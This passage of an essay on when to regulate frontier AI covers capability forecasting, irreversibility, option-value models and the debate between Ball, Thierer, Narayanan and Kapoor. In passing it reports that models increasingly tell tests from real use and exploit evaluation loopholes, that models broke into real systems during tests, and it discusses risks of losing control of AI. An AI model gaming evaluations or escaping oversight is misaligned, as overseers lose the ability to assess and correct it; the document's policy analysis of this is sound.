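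Better forecasts are possible for some skills. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used test scores from about 5,000 existing models and 2,000 newly evaluated ones. For each of six tests, they estimated a ceiling, the score that 98% of models at a given level of compute would not exceed. This is roughly the best score a developer could expect from that much compute. They estimated the ceilings using models from one period and checked them against models from the following three months. On four tests, the share of new models at or below the ceiling stayed within two percentage points of 98%. On difficult mathematics the ceiling kept rising, which means that developers were getting more out of the same compute.

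This is limited evidence about frontier models. To avoid extrapolation, Zhang and colleagues checked the curve only at levels of compute that earlier models had already reached, but regulators care most about models that use more compute than any before them. The study also made forecasts only a few months ahead, covered openly available models, and tested skills such as following instructions and answering science questions. The method might also forecast dangerous abilities, but somebody would have to show that it does.

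Developers may also get some warning during training. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) describes a system that predicts when an ability will appear during a run. The system gave no false alarms in eighteen test runs where data had been withheld or the model's design changed so that the ability would never appear. That is encouraging, but the sample is small. A system with a true false-alarm rate of 15% would still get through eighteen independent runs without an error about one time in twenty. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that the internal machinery for an ability sometimes forms before the model shows the ability in its behaviour, which could also provide warning. Either kind of warning could help a developer stop a run, but it would come too late for a legislature that had not already decided what should happen next.

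Even a finished model can be hard to assess. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which models trained to sound warmer made certain serious errors, including giving unsafe medical advice, 10 to 30 percentage points more often. Their scores on standard tests hardly changed. Developers also keep much of the evidence to themselves, including what they learn from internal models that are more capable than the ones they sell. So waiting, however long, would not necessarily have given an official in 2023 the information that a company's own staff already had.

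### What made early control easier

Frontier AI in 2023 resembled civil aviation in that a few competent organisations were responsible for most of the risk. Training a leading model now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and Bengio and colleagues report that the cost has risen about 3.5-fold each year since 2020. Of the notable models released in 2024, 64.5% came from the United States and 24.2% from China, so two governments had authority over most of the important companies.

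The physical requirements also helped, because few companies could buy the thousands of chips that a run at the 10^26 threshold would have needed, and a building full of them is hard to hide from its landlord or electricity supplier. *Architecture Without an Architect?* emphasises that governments still have considerable power over markets, infrastructure, strategic inputs and the firms, even though a few companies decide what to build and when to release it.

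The comparison with aviation fails politically because nearly everyone agrees that airlines should take strict precautions against crashes, while there was no such agreement about AI in 2023. A company that delayed a model for more testing could lose customers to a less careful competitor, and governments similarly worried about falling behind other countries. The physical bottleneck also applies mainly to training, since running a finished model costs far less. Bengio and colleagues say developers have begun trying to spread training across many sites, which may weaken the bottleneck further if it succeeds.

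### Four ways in which decisions become irreversible

Control over AI can become harder for at least four reasons, and a rule that addresses one may do nothing about the others.

Publishing a model's weights is the most abrupt way for it to become hard to control, since nobody can recall saved copies. Hosting sites can take the file down, but that mainly stops casual users. Users can also train the model further to remove its safeguards and ignore the developer's fixes. Parson saw a similar problem in gene-editing kits, which hobbyists could buy for about $200 in 2016. He thought that once such a capability has spread, a government can either control an earlier stage of the research or hope for the best.

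Most leading developers keep the weights of their best models private, so it matters a great deal how soon someone else publishes an equally capable model. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the gap at less than a year. By at least one measure it has since shrunk. In "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?", Sebastian Raschka (December 2026) calculated that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Epoch AI (October 2026), in "Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber", found a longer gap in the ability to attack and defend computer systems. Releasing a model's weights is irreversible, but it may still be harmless, depending on what the model can do.

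Commercial dependence, which builds up gradually, is closest to what Collingridge meant by entrenchment. Bengio and colleagues estimated that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, and found that people had adopted AI faster than the personal computer. In some countries more than half the population used it, while in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the figure was probably below 10%. By September 2026, OpenAI alone had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to its "DevDay 2026 Recap". Developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres, which they can recover only if people keep buying AI services. A few models also support applications in healthcare, finance and education, so withdrawing one would disrupt many organisations that had no part in building it.

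This kind of dependence may nevertheless be easier to manage than dependence on the car. A government that banned leaded petrol still had to deal with all the engines designed to use it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change it for every customer at once. Customers depend on having a capable model, and most would not notice if it became worse at designing viruses. Rules that require changes to a hosted model can therefore cause little disruption long after withdrawing the model would cause a great deal. This advantage disappears if the dangerous ability is the same one customers are paying for, as may be true of finding flaws in software.

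An industry's political influence is harder to measure. Parson describes how constituencies form around a technology and defend it, which can happen well before most people depend on it. *Architecture Without an Architect?* observes that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory "even as they oppose any specific proposals in practice". Parson cites Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters, who found that when the safe level of fishing is uncertain, political pressure pushes officials towards optimistic estimates. Similar pressure could affect how governments read ambiguous evidence about AI, particularly when they regard the industry as a strategic asset. Companies can also lose influence. *Architecture Without an Architect?* points out that major changes in international institutions have usually followed a crisis, so a scandal or accident might allow a rule that companies had blocked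 for years.

A catastrophe is irreversible in a different way from published weights, dependent customers and lobbying, which make a remedy harder to apply. After a catastrophe, the technology may still be easy to change, and the public may be eager to change it, but the deaths cannot be undone. Collingridge's advice to make mistakes easy to correct is little help when one mistake could do most of the damage. Parson's optimism about pollution, where controls eventually caught up, depended on having time to introduce them.

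### Evidence that arrives after the cheap remedy has gone

Complexity theory studies systems with many interacting parts, such as ecosystems and financial markets. Damage in these systems can spread, as when a power failure brings down the internet, which then causes further power failures. Drawing on this theory, Kolt and colleagues argue that AI systems are vulnerable to similar cascades because many applications rely on the same few models and companies are connecting those models to other systems. A flaw in one model may then cause failures in many places at once.

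Early in a pandemic, officials know little about the disease, but closing a border can still keep it out. Later they know much more, but closing the border achieves very little because the disease is already inside the country. The case for a strong measure can therefore weaken as the evidence improves. If AI risks spread like a disease, a regulator who waits for conclusive evidence may get it only after intervention has become more expensive or less effective. Kolt and colleagues suggest acting on incomplete information instead, for example by tightening a safety standard when interim tests reveal a dangerous ability.

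Their reasoning about costs can be put in figures. Suppose a fault causes damage *d* in the first month, and the monthly damage then grows by a factor *r* as it spreads. Over *n* months the total is

*d* × (*r*^*n* − 1) / (*r* − 1)

A precaution that costs *c* each month costs *c* × *n* over *n* months. If the damage starts at $1 million a month and doubles every month, it totals $1,023 million after ten months, while a precaution costing $5 million a month totals $50 million. The precaution looks like a waste of money in the first month, when it costs five times as much as the damage, but over ten months it would cost about a twentieth as much.

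The result depends almost entirely on the assumption that damage spreads. If damage stayed at $1 million a month, it would total $10 million after ten months, and the precaution would not be worth buying. Many AI harms may be like this. One person's loss to a scam does not by itself cause anyone else to lose money, though the scammer may reuse the method. Kolt and colleagues accept that the degree of connection between systems is a central consideration and needs to be examined case by case. They also claim only that the costs of early intervention are "often linear and additive". That seems right for an extra safety check, but the costs of a rule that delayed a useful technology could also grow over time if other inventions depended on it.

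Another weakness of the pandemic comparison is that doctors can measure how fast cases of a disease are doubling, while nobody has measured such a rate for most of the AI cascades that people fear. The argument is therefore a good reason not to demand complete proof when there are signs that damage is spreading, but it is less useful for deciding how much to spend on preventing a cascade that may never start.

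### Whether knowledge and entrenchment grow at the same speed

Collingridge left "early" and "late" vague, so a critic might call them a false choice. Knowledge of a technology and dependence on it both grow gradually, and there may be years when a government knows enough to act and can still do so without too much disruption.

The objection is correct, but the dilemma remains as a question of whether the evidence becomes strong enough to justify a rule before the rule becomes too expensive or ineffective. Regulation can work only in the period between these two points, so the evidence has to come first. Parson's successes fit this description because governments understood ordinary pollution early enough, and they kept control of aviation and collider research long enough for imperfect knowledge to be sufficient.

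Whether the two premises hold for frontier AI depends on the harm. Fraud using a hosted model is a fairly easy case, since people already understand fraud and the company can change the model at any time. Emotional dependence on chatbots is a much harder case. Companies can gain hundreds of millions of users in the time it takes researchers to run one long-term study, and by then some of those users may not want to give up the product.

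Published weights are the case where the objection helps least, because control over a file does not decline by degrees. Let *g* be the time between the first closed model with a dangerous ability and the first open-weight model with the same ability. Let *e* be the time that testers need to establish the danger, and *m* the time that a government needs to put a rule in force. The rule arrives before publication only if

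*e* + *m* < *g*

If the gap is three months and testing takes two, the government has less than one month to act. If the gap is seven months, it has less than five. Bengio and colleagues note that major legislation usually takes years to draft, negotiate and implement, so a government that starts writing a law when the closed model appears will almost certainly be too late. An agency that already had the necessary powers might act in time. The calculation depends on the gap for dangerous abilities being similar to the gap on public tests, and on the government having authority over whoever publishes the weights, which it often lacks when the developer is in another country.

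Knowledge about AI can also go out of date. Chemists' findings about lead in petrol still applied to the next year's petrol, but tests of one AI model may be a poor guide to its successor, which can have new abilities and new ways of failing. Bengio and colleagues report that testing before release has become harder because models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A regulator could therefore understand the leading models less well in 2026 than in 2023, despite three more years of research. AI developers make major changes several times a year, and Parson noticed that in complex systems such as nuclear power and aviation, operators learn most while the design stays stable and know least just after a major change.

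Control can become easier over time as well as harder. Since January 2025, several jurisdictions have introduced safety disclosures, whistleblower protections or incident reporting systems, and officials who receive this information should need less time to act on the next problem. Most of these measures are so new that their usefulness in practice is still unclear.

The speed of institutions therefore matters as much as the growth of knowledge or dependence. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) explains this using a feedback loop, in which someone observes a system, compares it with what they intended and corrects any difference. If the system changes faster than its overseers can understand it and respond, they may keep formal authority but lose practical control. Collecting evidence sooner shortens only one part of the loop.

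Parson's proposal would shorten the remaining delay. Where waiting for better knowledge could allow serious harm, he wanted governments to be more willing to impose controls without knowing exactly which ones they needed, and to keep the ability to tighten, loosen or redirect those controls later. He also wanted to give technically competent bodies more authority, including some power to decide which technologies the rules cover. He acknowledged that regulated companies would need some means of appeal, and that power would move from elected legislatures to experts.

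## When waiting for information is worth its cost

A government can impose a control early and loosen it later, as Parson wanted, or it can wait. Which is better depends on what it would learn by waiting, what could go wrong in the meantime, and how hard the control would be to remove. Economists have studied this trade-off since the 1970s, beginning with decisions about land.

### The value of keeping a choice open

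Suppose a government can drain a wetland for farming now, or wait and decide later. Draining is irreversible. The drained land will bring a benefit of 60 in later years. The intact wetland will turn out to be worth either 100 or nothing, with equal chances, and the government will find out which before it makes the later decision.

If officials compare today's averages, draining is better, at 60 against 50. If they wait, they can keep the wetland when it is worth 100 and drain it when it is worth nothing, which gives an average of 80. The gain of 20 over draining now is the option value, the value of keeping the choice open. An irreversible act makes sense now only if its early gains at least match the option value, so the farmland would have to earn at least 20 more than the wetland in the meantime.

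Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, introduced this idea, and Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, later set out the formula in a simple form, which amounts to

option value = E[max(*D*, *P*)] − max(E[*D*], E[*P*])

Here *D* is the later benefit if the land is developed, *P* is the later benefit if it is preserved, and E is the average over the possible outcomes. The left side is what officials can expect if they choose after learning the facts, and the right side is what they can expect if they choose beforehand. The difference is never negative, because officials who learn the facts are free to ignore them. It doesn't depend on officials disliking risk.

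In a 1994 book, Dixit and Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies. A firm that can build a factory now or next year should not build now just because expected revenue exceeds the cost, since it can't recover the money once spent and will know more about prices next year. Fisher showed that their option value and the environmental one are formally the same. In both cases, waiting has value only because the decision maker learns something in the meantime and can still act on it.

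Arrow and Fisher also assumed that the information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land, an assumption that Fisher and Hanemann (1985) call "independent learning" in *Quasi-Option Value*. This is plausible for a wetland, but whether it holds for AI is one of the main points in dispute.

### Irreversible harm and irreversible rules

A rule can be hard to undo, just as the loss of the wetland is, so option value does not always favour caution about new technology. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, writes that these two kinds of irreversibility "work in opposite directions". If damage is permanent, a government has a reason to act before it is certain. If the cost of a policy cannot be recovered, such as money that power stations have spent on pollution filters, the government has a reason to wait until it knows that the policy is necessary.

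In a numerical example from Pindyck, a policy to eliminate a pollutant costs $2 billion and prevents damage worth $2.5 billion on average, so under an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the government should adopt it now. In ten years, however, the government will learn whether each ton does half as much damage as expected or one and a half times as much. Waiting until then would save an expected $1.330 billion in policy costs and add $1.243 billion in pollution damage, for a net gain of $87 million.

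Changing one assumption can reverse this result. If the pollutant disappears from the environment at half the assumed rate, the extra damage from waiting rises to $1.492 billion and the government should act now. It should also act now if the pollutant disappears at the original rate but repealing the policy would recover 90% of its cost. In Pindyck's formula, acting now becomes the better choice when the recoverable share reaches about 75%. Making a rule easier to undo can therefore justify acting now, even without new evidence about the harm.

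Greater uncertainty about the damage, with the same average, makes waiting more attractive in this model. If each ton might do either no damage or twice the expected damage, the advantage of waiting grows from $87 million to $506 million, because the government might learn that it never needed the policy. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle". The result depends on pollution building up gradually, so that waiting ten years adds at most ten years' worth of pollution. Many people who worry about frontier AI expect the harm to come more suddenly.

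### A worked example with a sudden loss

A simple calculation can include both a sudden loss and a rule that might be hard to repeal. Suppose a technology is dangerous with probability *p* = 0.2. A strict rule costs 10 now and *K* = 30 later, in, say, billions of dollars. If the technology proves harmless, the government repeals the rule with probability *r* and avoids the later cost. If the technology is dangerous, the rule stays and prevents the harm.

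The government could instead wait. If the technology is harmless, waiting causes no loss. If it is dangerous, a loss of *L* = 200 occurs with probability *q* before anyone can act. Otherwise the government discovers the danger in time and adopts the rule at cost *K*.

The expected cost of acting now is

10 + 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × (1 − *r*) × 30 = 16 + 24(1 − *r*)

and the expected cost of waiting is

0.2 × [200*q* + 30(1 − *q*)] = 6 + 34*q*

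So acting now is cheaper if 10 + 24(1 − *r*) < 34*q*. When repeal is certain, this is true for any *q* above about 0.29. When repeal is impossible, acting now is never cheaper, because both choices cost 40 even if the loss is sure to follow from the danger.

Suppose the government can also impose a reporting duty that costs 1 and halves *q*, because officials hear of problems earlier. The total is then 7 + 17*q*. With *q* = 0.4, the choices compare as follows:

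| Policy | Expected cost | Cost when *q* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rule now, repeal certain if harmless | 16 | 16 |
| Strict rule now, repeal has an even chance if harmless | 28 | 28 |
| Wait | 6 + 34*q* | 19.6 |
| Reporting duty, and officials act on the reports | 7 + 17*q* | 13.8 |
| Reporting duty, and nobody acts on the reports | 7 + 34*q* | 20.6 |

At this value of *q*, a strict rule beats waiting only if the chance of repeal is above 85%. That is a high bar, and whether governments meet it is an empirical question. The reporting duty does better than either, but a strict rule with certain repeal overtakes it once *q* passes about 0.53, because earlier warning doesn't help enough when disaster is likely to arrive before officials can respond.

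The halving of *q* is an assumption, and real reporting laws may reduce it by more or less than that. But a duty this light needs to reduce *q* by only about 7% to be better than waiting, and by about a third to be better than the strict rule when its repeal is certain.

Companies deciding whether to adopt AI face a similar choice. *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, a 2026 model of firms adopting AI, compares full deployment, waiting, and a low-cost pilot. The pilot preserves the option to deploy later and teaches the firm things about its own operations that it would not learn by waiting. The paper also cites Adner and Levinthal's warning that a sequence of decisions counts as a real option only if someone has a credible right to act later and a limit on what they can lose. An agency that receives reports but has no power to intervene lacks that right, so the last row of the table is the worst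 choice apart from the rule that might not be repealed.

Reports also have to contain the right information. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models AI companies that gain speed by skipping safety work and are supervised by private regulators paid by the government. Paying regulators only when they catch a violation works badly in the model. Companies behave well when they see that a regulator is competent, so a competent regulator catches nobody and earns nothing. The paper recommends paying regulators unless they miss unsafe behaviour they should have found.

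In the example, *q* reflects how quickly people learn relative to how quickly harm develops. A climate exercise in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) has the same structure. Waiting can be best when people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, while early action is best when learning is slow and a tipping point may be close.

### Formal models of AI regulation

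The example allows only two moments of decision, but economists have also modeled technologies that spread over many years while people learn about them. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024, first circulated in 2023), Acemoglu and Lensman model an economy whose industries can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If it does, some industries cannot switch back, and the damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become.

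An industry should adopt the new technology once this year's gain exceeds the expected loss, which is the chance of a disaster this year times the chance of being unable to switch back times the loss from being stuck. As time passes without a disaster, people learn that the technology is less likely to be dangerous. In the paper's example, the technology has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and if it is, a disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive. Twenty years without a disaster would reduce the 20% to about 8%.

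The best path is therefore slow at first and faster later. If half of the industries cannot switch back and damage is one to five times their output, full adoption takes about 40 years. If the new technology improves at 3.8% a year instead of 2.6%, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Acemoglu and Lensman admit that this seems paradoxical, but faster improvement makes a disaster worse and makes the distant future so valuable that a few years' delay hardly matters. The second effect depends on their assumption that people discount the future at 4% a year, only just above the growth rate.

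Companies would adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. The paper shows that taxes can correct this if the government sets them industry by industry. If it can't, it can still improve matters by letting low-risk industries use the technology freely and making high-risk ones wait, which the paper calls a regulatory sandbox.

They say the result changes when the damage is smaller than the benefits. Faster improvement is then a reason to adopt sooner, though still gradually. Faster adoption can also be best if regulation can prevent misuse, or if people learn about the harms by using the technology.

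Gans (2024) models learning by use in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. He assumes two periods and a harm that nobody can detect until people adopt AI. Wider adoption in the first period raises the chance of detecting the harm before the second.

Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period, does damage of 2 if it is harmful, and has a 60% chance of being harmful. Adoption loses 0.2 on average in the first period, but it also reveals whether AI is harmful, so people can stop if it is and continue if it isn't. If the second period counts for 90% as much as the first, the chance to continue is worth 0.9 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.36. This is more than the 0.2 loss, so adopting AI is worthwhile even though it is more likely than not to be harmful.

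The conclusion depends on being able to stop adoption. If adoption were permanent, full adoption would lose another 0.18 in the second period, for a total loss of 0.38. Gans finds that when adoption is permanent, the chance to learn by use makes an optimistic planner more cautious and can make a pessimistic one more willing to experiment. When laboratories can detect the harm, people have no reason to adopt AI to learn about it.

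Which paper's model fits depends on the harm. Developers can test whether an AI system helps with cyberattacks before release, which is close to what Acemoglu and Lensman assume. Gans notes that a laboratory can identify direct effects but not how people will change their behaviour once a product is widely used. Emotional dependence on chatbots is a harm of the second kind. Delaying release would have taught researchers little about it, while a limited release followed by careful study might have taught them a good deal.

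Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning at once. They assume that no one can reverse the spread of a technology, that the company may know more than the regulator and is more willing than society to gamble, and that the regulator doesn't know how the company learns. They prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee by capping how fast the company can scale up and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. If a company this willing to gamble still chooses to go slower than the cap, its reason for caution is good for society too, so the regulator only needs to stop it from going too fast.

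The adjustable cap is also the only policy with this guarantee that a regulator would never have reason to abandon later. In *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), the same two economists had found that a fixed tax with a hard limit on experimentation works in a similar way, and that policies without a hard limit can perform arbitrarily badly. Neither result shows where to set the limit, which depends on disputed estimates of benefit and harm.

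Koh and Sanguanmoo suggest that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models "seems premature" in hindsight, since more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and scaling had taught people a great deal. The knowledge gained from scaling is a fair point in favour of learning by doing, but the absence of significant harm is weaker evidence than it looks. In the worked example with *q* = 0.4, the loss occurs only 8% of the time (0.2 × 0.4), so a government that waits will usually escape harm even though waiting was the worse choice on average. Koh and Sanguanmoo also wrote in June 2026, before Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real systems during tests.

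In all these models, time passes while people learn. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines what a company does with that time. (Li Gan and Joshua Gans are different economists.) In its model, a regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of losing control of AI below a ceiling and to delay no stage of development by more than twelve months, so that a rival doesn't take the lead. Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on how much protection safety research produces, which nobody has measured.

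In Gan's scenario, the most capable model would be about 57 times too dangerous without protection, so safety research must halve the danger nearly six times. If each halving takes 2.9 months with all of the company's computing power, the work takes about 17 months. Development would take 18 months at full speed, and the permitted delay extends this to 30 months. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, it will take longer than 30 months, and the regulator will have to break one of its promises.

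Gan proposes using the delay entirely for safety research, then following the original development schedule from a later start. Because computing power keeps growing, the later development needs a smaller share of it, and the company can put the rest into safety. At the lowest productivity for which this policy works, it leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years' services. The 75% comes from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a group that has proposed ways to slow AI development, and the 8% is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it. Regardless of these figures, a pause achieves much less if nobody does safety research during it.

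### Limits of the calculation

Nobody knows *p* for frontier AI, and experts disagree enough that the best policy can depend on whose estimate is used. In the worked example with *q* = 0.4, a strict rule with certain repeal beats waiting only if *p* is above about 15%. An official who thinks the chance of danger is 10% should therefore prefer waiting, and one who thinks it is 20% should prefer the rule. Both should prefer a reporting duty if one is available, because it is the best of the three options for any *p* between about 3% and 26%. This range is a better argument for reporting than the single figure of 13.8, which depends on one guess about *p*.

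Very large losses cause a different problem. If *L* is 20,000 instead of 200, a strict rule with certain repeal is justified even if the chance of the loss is only about one in 2,000. Nobody can estimate a risk of this kind that precisely, so the result depends almost entirely on the size of *L*. Acemoglu and Lensman point to work by Charles Jones in which AI speeds up growth but might cause human extinction, and the answer depends heavily on how much people dislike risk and whether there is a limit to how much extra wealth can benefit them.

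An enormous benefit can dominate the sum in the same way. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people alive now and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He concludes that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Someone who also counts the people who would never be born after an extinction could reach the opposite conclusion from the same probabilities, so more evidence about AI would not settle the disagreement.

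The example also assumes that people learn whether the technology is dangerous under every policy. If they can learn only from deployment, a strict rule may prevent anyone from collecting the evidence that would justify repealing it. A government willing to repeal an unnecessary rule might then never find out that it is unnecessary. This lowers *r* in the calculation, and a fall from 1 to 0.5 raises the cost of acting now from 16 to 28. A rule that permits limited use under supervision would avoid some of this cost, provided that limited use is enough to reveal the harm and does not risk the large loss.

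Collingridge would have objected to this model because he regarded such choices as decisions under ignorance, and dividing technologies into harmless and dangerous assumes that someone already knows which dangers to look for. But unlike the other quantities, *r* describes the rule as well as the technology. Lawmakers can raise it without forecasting anything, by deciding before they pass a rule who will review it and who can repeal it.

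## The argument for waiting for evidence, and the replies

Some of the best-known opponents of early AI rules would accept a light reporting duty. Dean Ball, a policy writer, opposed SB 1047, a California bill aimed at catastrophic harm from frontier models, but in *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz* he wrote that he also advocated reporting requirements for frontier models. The dispute is mainly about stricter rules, which make developers guard against dangers that no model has yet shown. (Ball has since joined OpenAI to work on its policy, as he announced on the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, so he now has a stake in the answer that he did not have in 2024.)

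### Ball's three beliefs

In *The Timing of AI Regulation*, a 2024 essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball argued that lawmakers should wait until someone had demonstrated the potential for catastrophe more clearly. A later law could address the dangers that had proved likely, whereas a law passed in 2024 would be "stabbing in the dark". Evidence would also push the federal government to act, which Ball thought was better suited to the job than California. He worried that a law based on speculation would set a precedent for other promising technologies. He also thought AI progress might stall, as it had in earlier "AI winters", but so far it has not.

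Supporters of the bill replied that by the time the evidence arrived, it would be too late. Ball answered that this makes sense only to someone who believes three things together:

1. Models will leap from doing hardly any harm to being able to cause a catastrophe, which he put at around $500 million in damage.
2. Those models will be uncontrolled.
3. Governments will remain indifferent while this happens, over perhaps 6 to 18 months.

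He found the leap the most believable of the three. The damage from a cyberattack depends more on the target's size than on the attacker's skill, so a modest gain in a model's ability could expose valuable, badly defended targets.

He thought a loss of control much less likely, and he considered four ways it could happen. A developer might publish the weights of a leading model from the start, but only a fanatical one would spend billions of dollars on a dangerous model and then give it away. A company that kept its model private might control it poorly, but such companies can monitor customers, detect repeated attempts to get round the model's refusals, and cut off those responsible. Open-weight developers such as Meta and Mistral might copy a dangerous model and publish their version, but they have investors and reputations to protect. Finally, a hostile state might build its own dangerous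 model, but the threat of a lawsuit from California's attorney general would not deter it.

### Whether the argument for early rules needs all three

As with published weights, waiting fails if the harm arrives before the government has a rule in force, so what matters is whether the response takes longer than the warning allows. A sudden leap shortens the warning, and an indifferent government lengthens the response. If the warning comes two months ahead, even a government that is alarmed from the first day and acts within six months is too late. If a law takes three years, a danger can grow gradually for two years and still arrive first. The first and third beliefs are therefore partly substitutes for each other. The argument also needs only a government that responds too slowly, which is a weaker assumption than indifference.

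The argument does need some version of the second belief, since a dangerous model that stays under control does no great harm. But any one of Ball's four routes is enough. Suppose someone thinks each has only a 20% chance of happening, independently of the others. The chance of at least one is

1 − 0.8^4 ≈ 0.59

So a person can disbelieve each of the four and still expect one of them to come true. If the same person puts the chance of a leap at 50% and the chance that government is too slow at 30%, the chance of all three together is about 9%. These numbers are illustrative, and 9% may be too low, because a sudden leap would leave both developers and governments less prepared. Even so, a person can favour an early rule without believing Ball's three propositions, as long as they think the combination is likely enough to justify the rule's drawbacks.

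Ball did address the cost, writing that public policy is expensive and that its advocates should offer "reasonable assurance" that it is worth it. That is a fair demand, but it is an argument about who has the burden of proof, and it can succeed even if the three beliefs are plausible.

His case also assumes that waiting will produce a better law. Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*, replied to Ball and others that many of their complaints, such as vague terms and short-staffed regulators, apply to every law. Salib is sceptical of most AI regulation and thinks the average AI bill is horrible. He would therefore accept a reasonably good one, because he expects a worse law or none if it fails. Whether that prediction was right depends on what legislatures did next.

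### Permissionless innovation and the pacing problem

Adam Thierer makes a broader case that does not depend on how AI develops. He defends "permissionless innovation", the view that people should be free to try new technologies by default and governments should deal with problems as they appear, unless someone makes a compelling case that a technology will cause serious harm.

In a 2018 post on the blog Technology Liberation Front, Thierer discussed the pacing problem, in which technology changes faster than law. He gave three causes: inventors keep combining existing technologies into new ones, the public soon gets used to new tools and expects better ones, and government has become less able to adapt. He called Collingridge's dilemma "simply a restatement of the pacing problem" that puts more emphasis on the social causes and implies a solution, controlling technologies while they are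 young.

The pacing problem is different from the Collingridge dilemma. A faster legislature would solve the pacing problem, but not the difficulty of predicting a technology's effects early on. Even if Parliament could have passed a law in an afternoon in 1908, its members would not have known about leaded petrol. A technology can also become entrenched slowly, as the car did over decades.

The solution Thierer implies matches the views of some later writers he quotes, such as the bioethicist Wendell Wallach, who wanted more control over potentially harmful technologies before they become entrenched. Collingridge, by contrast, thought early prediction was hopeless and wanted technologies that people could easily change. Thierer ends by predicting that society will adapt and "muddle through", Lindblom's phrase for the kind of policymaking Collingridge admired. They disagree mainly about whether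 this happens by itself. Collingridge thought people could muddle through only if they had given something up to keep their options open.

Thierer also complained that people who call for early governance rarely provide a blueprint. The criticism was reasonable in 2018 but applies less well to the proposals of 2023, which included reporting duties, standards and licences.

### Who has to prove what

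The rival to permissionless innovation is the precautionary principle. As Thierer describes it, developers must withhold or limit an innovation until they can prove that it will cause no harm. Governments agreed to a much weaker version in the Rio Declaration on Environment and Development (1992), which says that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This version does not require anyone to prove that a product is safe.

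The usual objection to the strong version of the precautionary principle is that it forbids too much. No developer can prove that a general-purpose model will never do harm, so the principle would amount to a ban. A ban can also do harm, for instance if it delays a medical discovery. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that a principle against taking any risk is paralysing because it rules out both regulation and inaction.

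Permissionless innovation relies on fixing problems after they occur, which does not work once model weights have been published or after a mass poisoning. Thierer would allow innovation by default unless there is a compelling case that it will cause serious harm. That case may depend on evidence that only the developer has, and the developer benefits from the default as long as nobody else sees it.

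Each rule is most defensible where the other is weakest, so a government does not have to choose one for all of AI. It could let developers release a better translation tool without permission and still demand evidence of safety from anyone who wants to publish the weights of a model that designs viruses. Deciding which rule should apply to a model is difficult before anyone has seen what it can do.

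### Resilience instead of restriction

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) give a different reason to wait. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which took decades to transform society. They argue that inventing a method, building products with it and getting organisations to adopt them are separate steps, and that each can only happen so fast. They want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in its own right and to rely mainly on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They warn that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal.

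Slow adoption gives little protection against misuse. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) acknowledges that an attacker does not have to wait for a large organisation to change how it works. Its argument about misuse depends instead on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society prepares.

They expect restrictions to delay the spread of dangerous abilities by only a few months. Governments could limit the spread of nuclear weapons because these require enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. The techniques for building AI, however, are well known, and other countries can catch up quickly. To prevent that spread, a government would have to restrict open-weight models and then access to hosted ones, and would need new powers each time models improved. If a single breakthrough later made training cheap, a society that had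 relied on restriction would have no other defence.

Software security is their best example of the alternative. Fuzzers, programs that search for flaws by feeding software huge numbers of unexpected inputs, have for years found vulnerabilities on a scale no person could match, and anyone can download them. Defenders came to use them routinely and had the advantage of knowing their own systems better than an attacker did. Governments could do something similar for biology by screening orders for synthetic genetic material and tracking dangerous substances, which would help whether or not an attacker had used AI.

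Kapoor and Narayanan admit that such transitions were painful. In the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites and search engines. They also say that schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly defended, and that the US government's record on resilience has been underwhelming. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses resilience as a reason not to regulate, because without a rule there may be no preparation at all. Even a few months' delay helps if defenders use it, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders that time.

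Resilience is also a form of early action. A hospital that replaces its old software now pays before any AI system has attacked it. The expense is easier to justify than a licence because the new software also helps protect against ordinary criminals, and in that respect resilience fits Collingridge's advice well. Resilience helps least against a single loss from which nobody can recover.

Kapoor and Narayanan wrote the 2026 essay as a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their view on jobs but not on safety. Thompson argues that AI develops abilities that even its makers do not foresee, and that governments are therefore justified in keeping some products off the market. If he is right, society cannot know which defences to build. Kapoor and Narayanan ask people who hold this view where they would stop, and whether they would ban open-weight models, require approval for every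 release, or restrict where researchers may travel.

### The evidence dilemma

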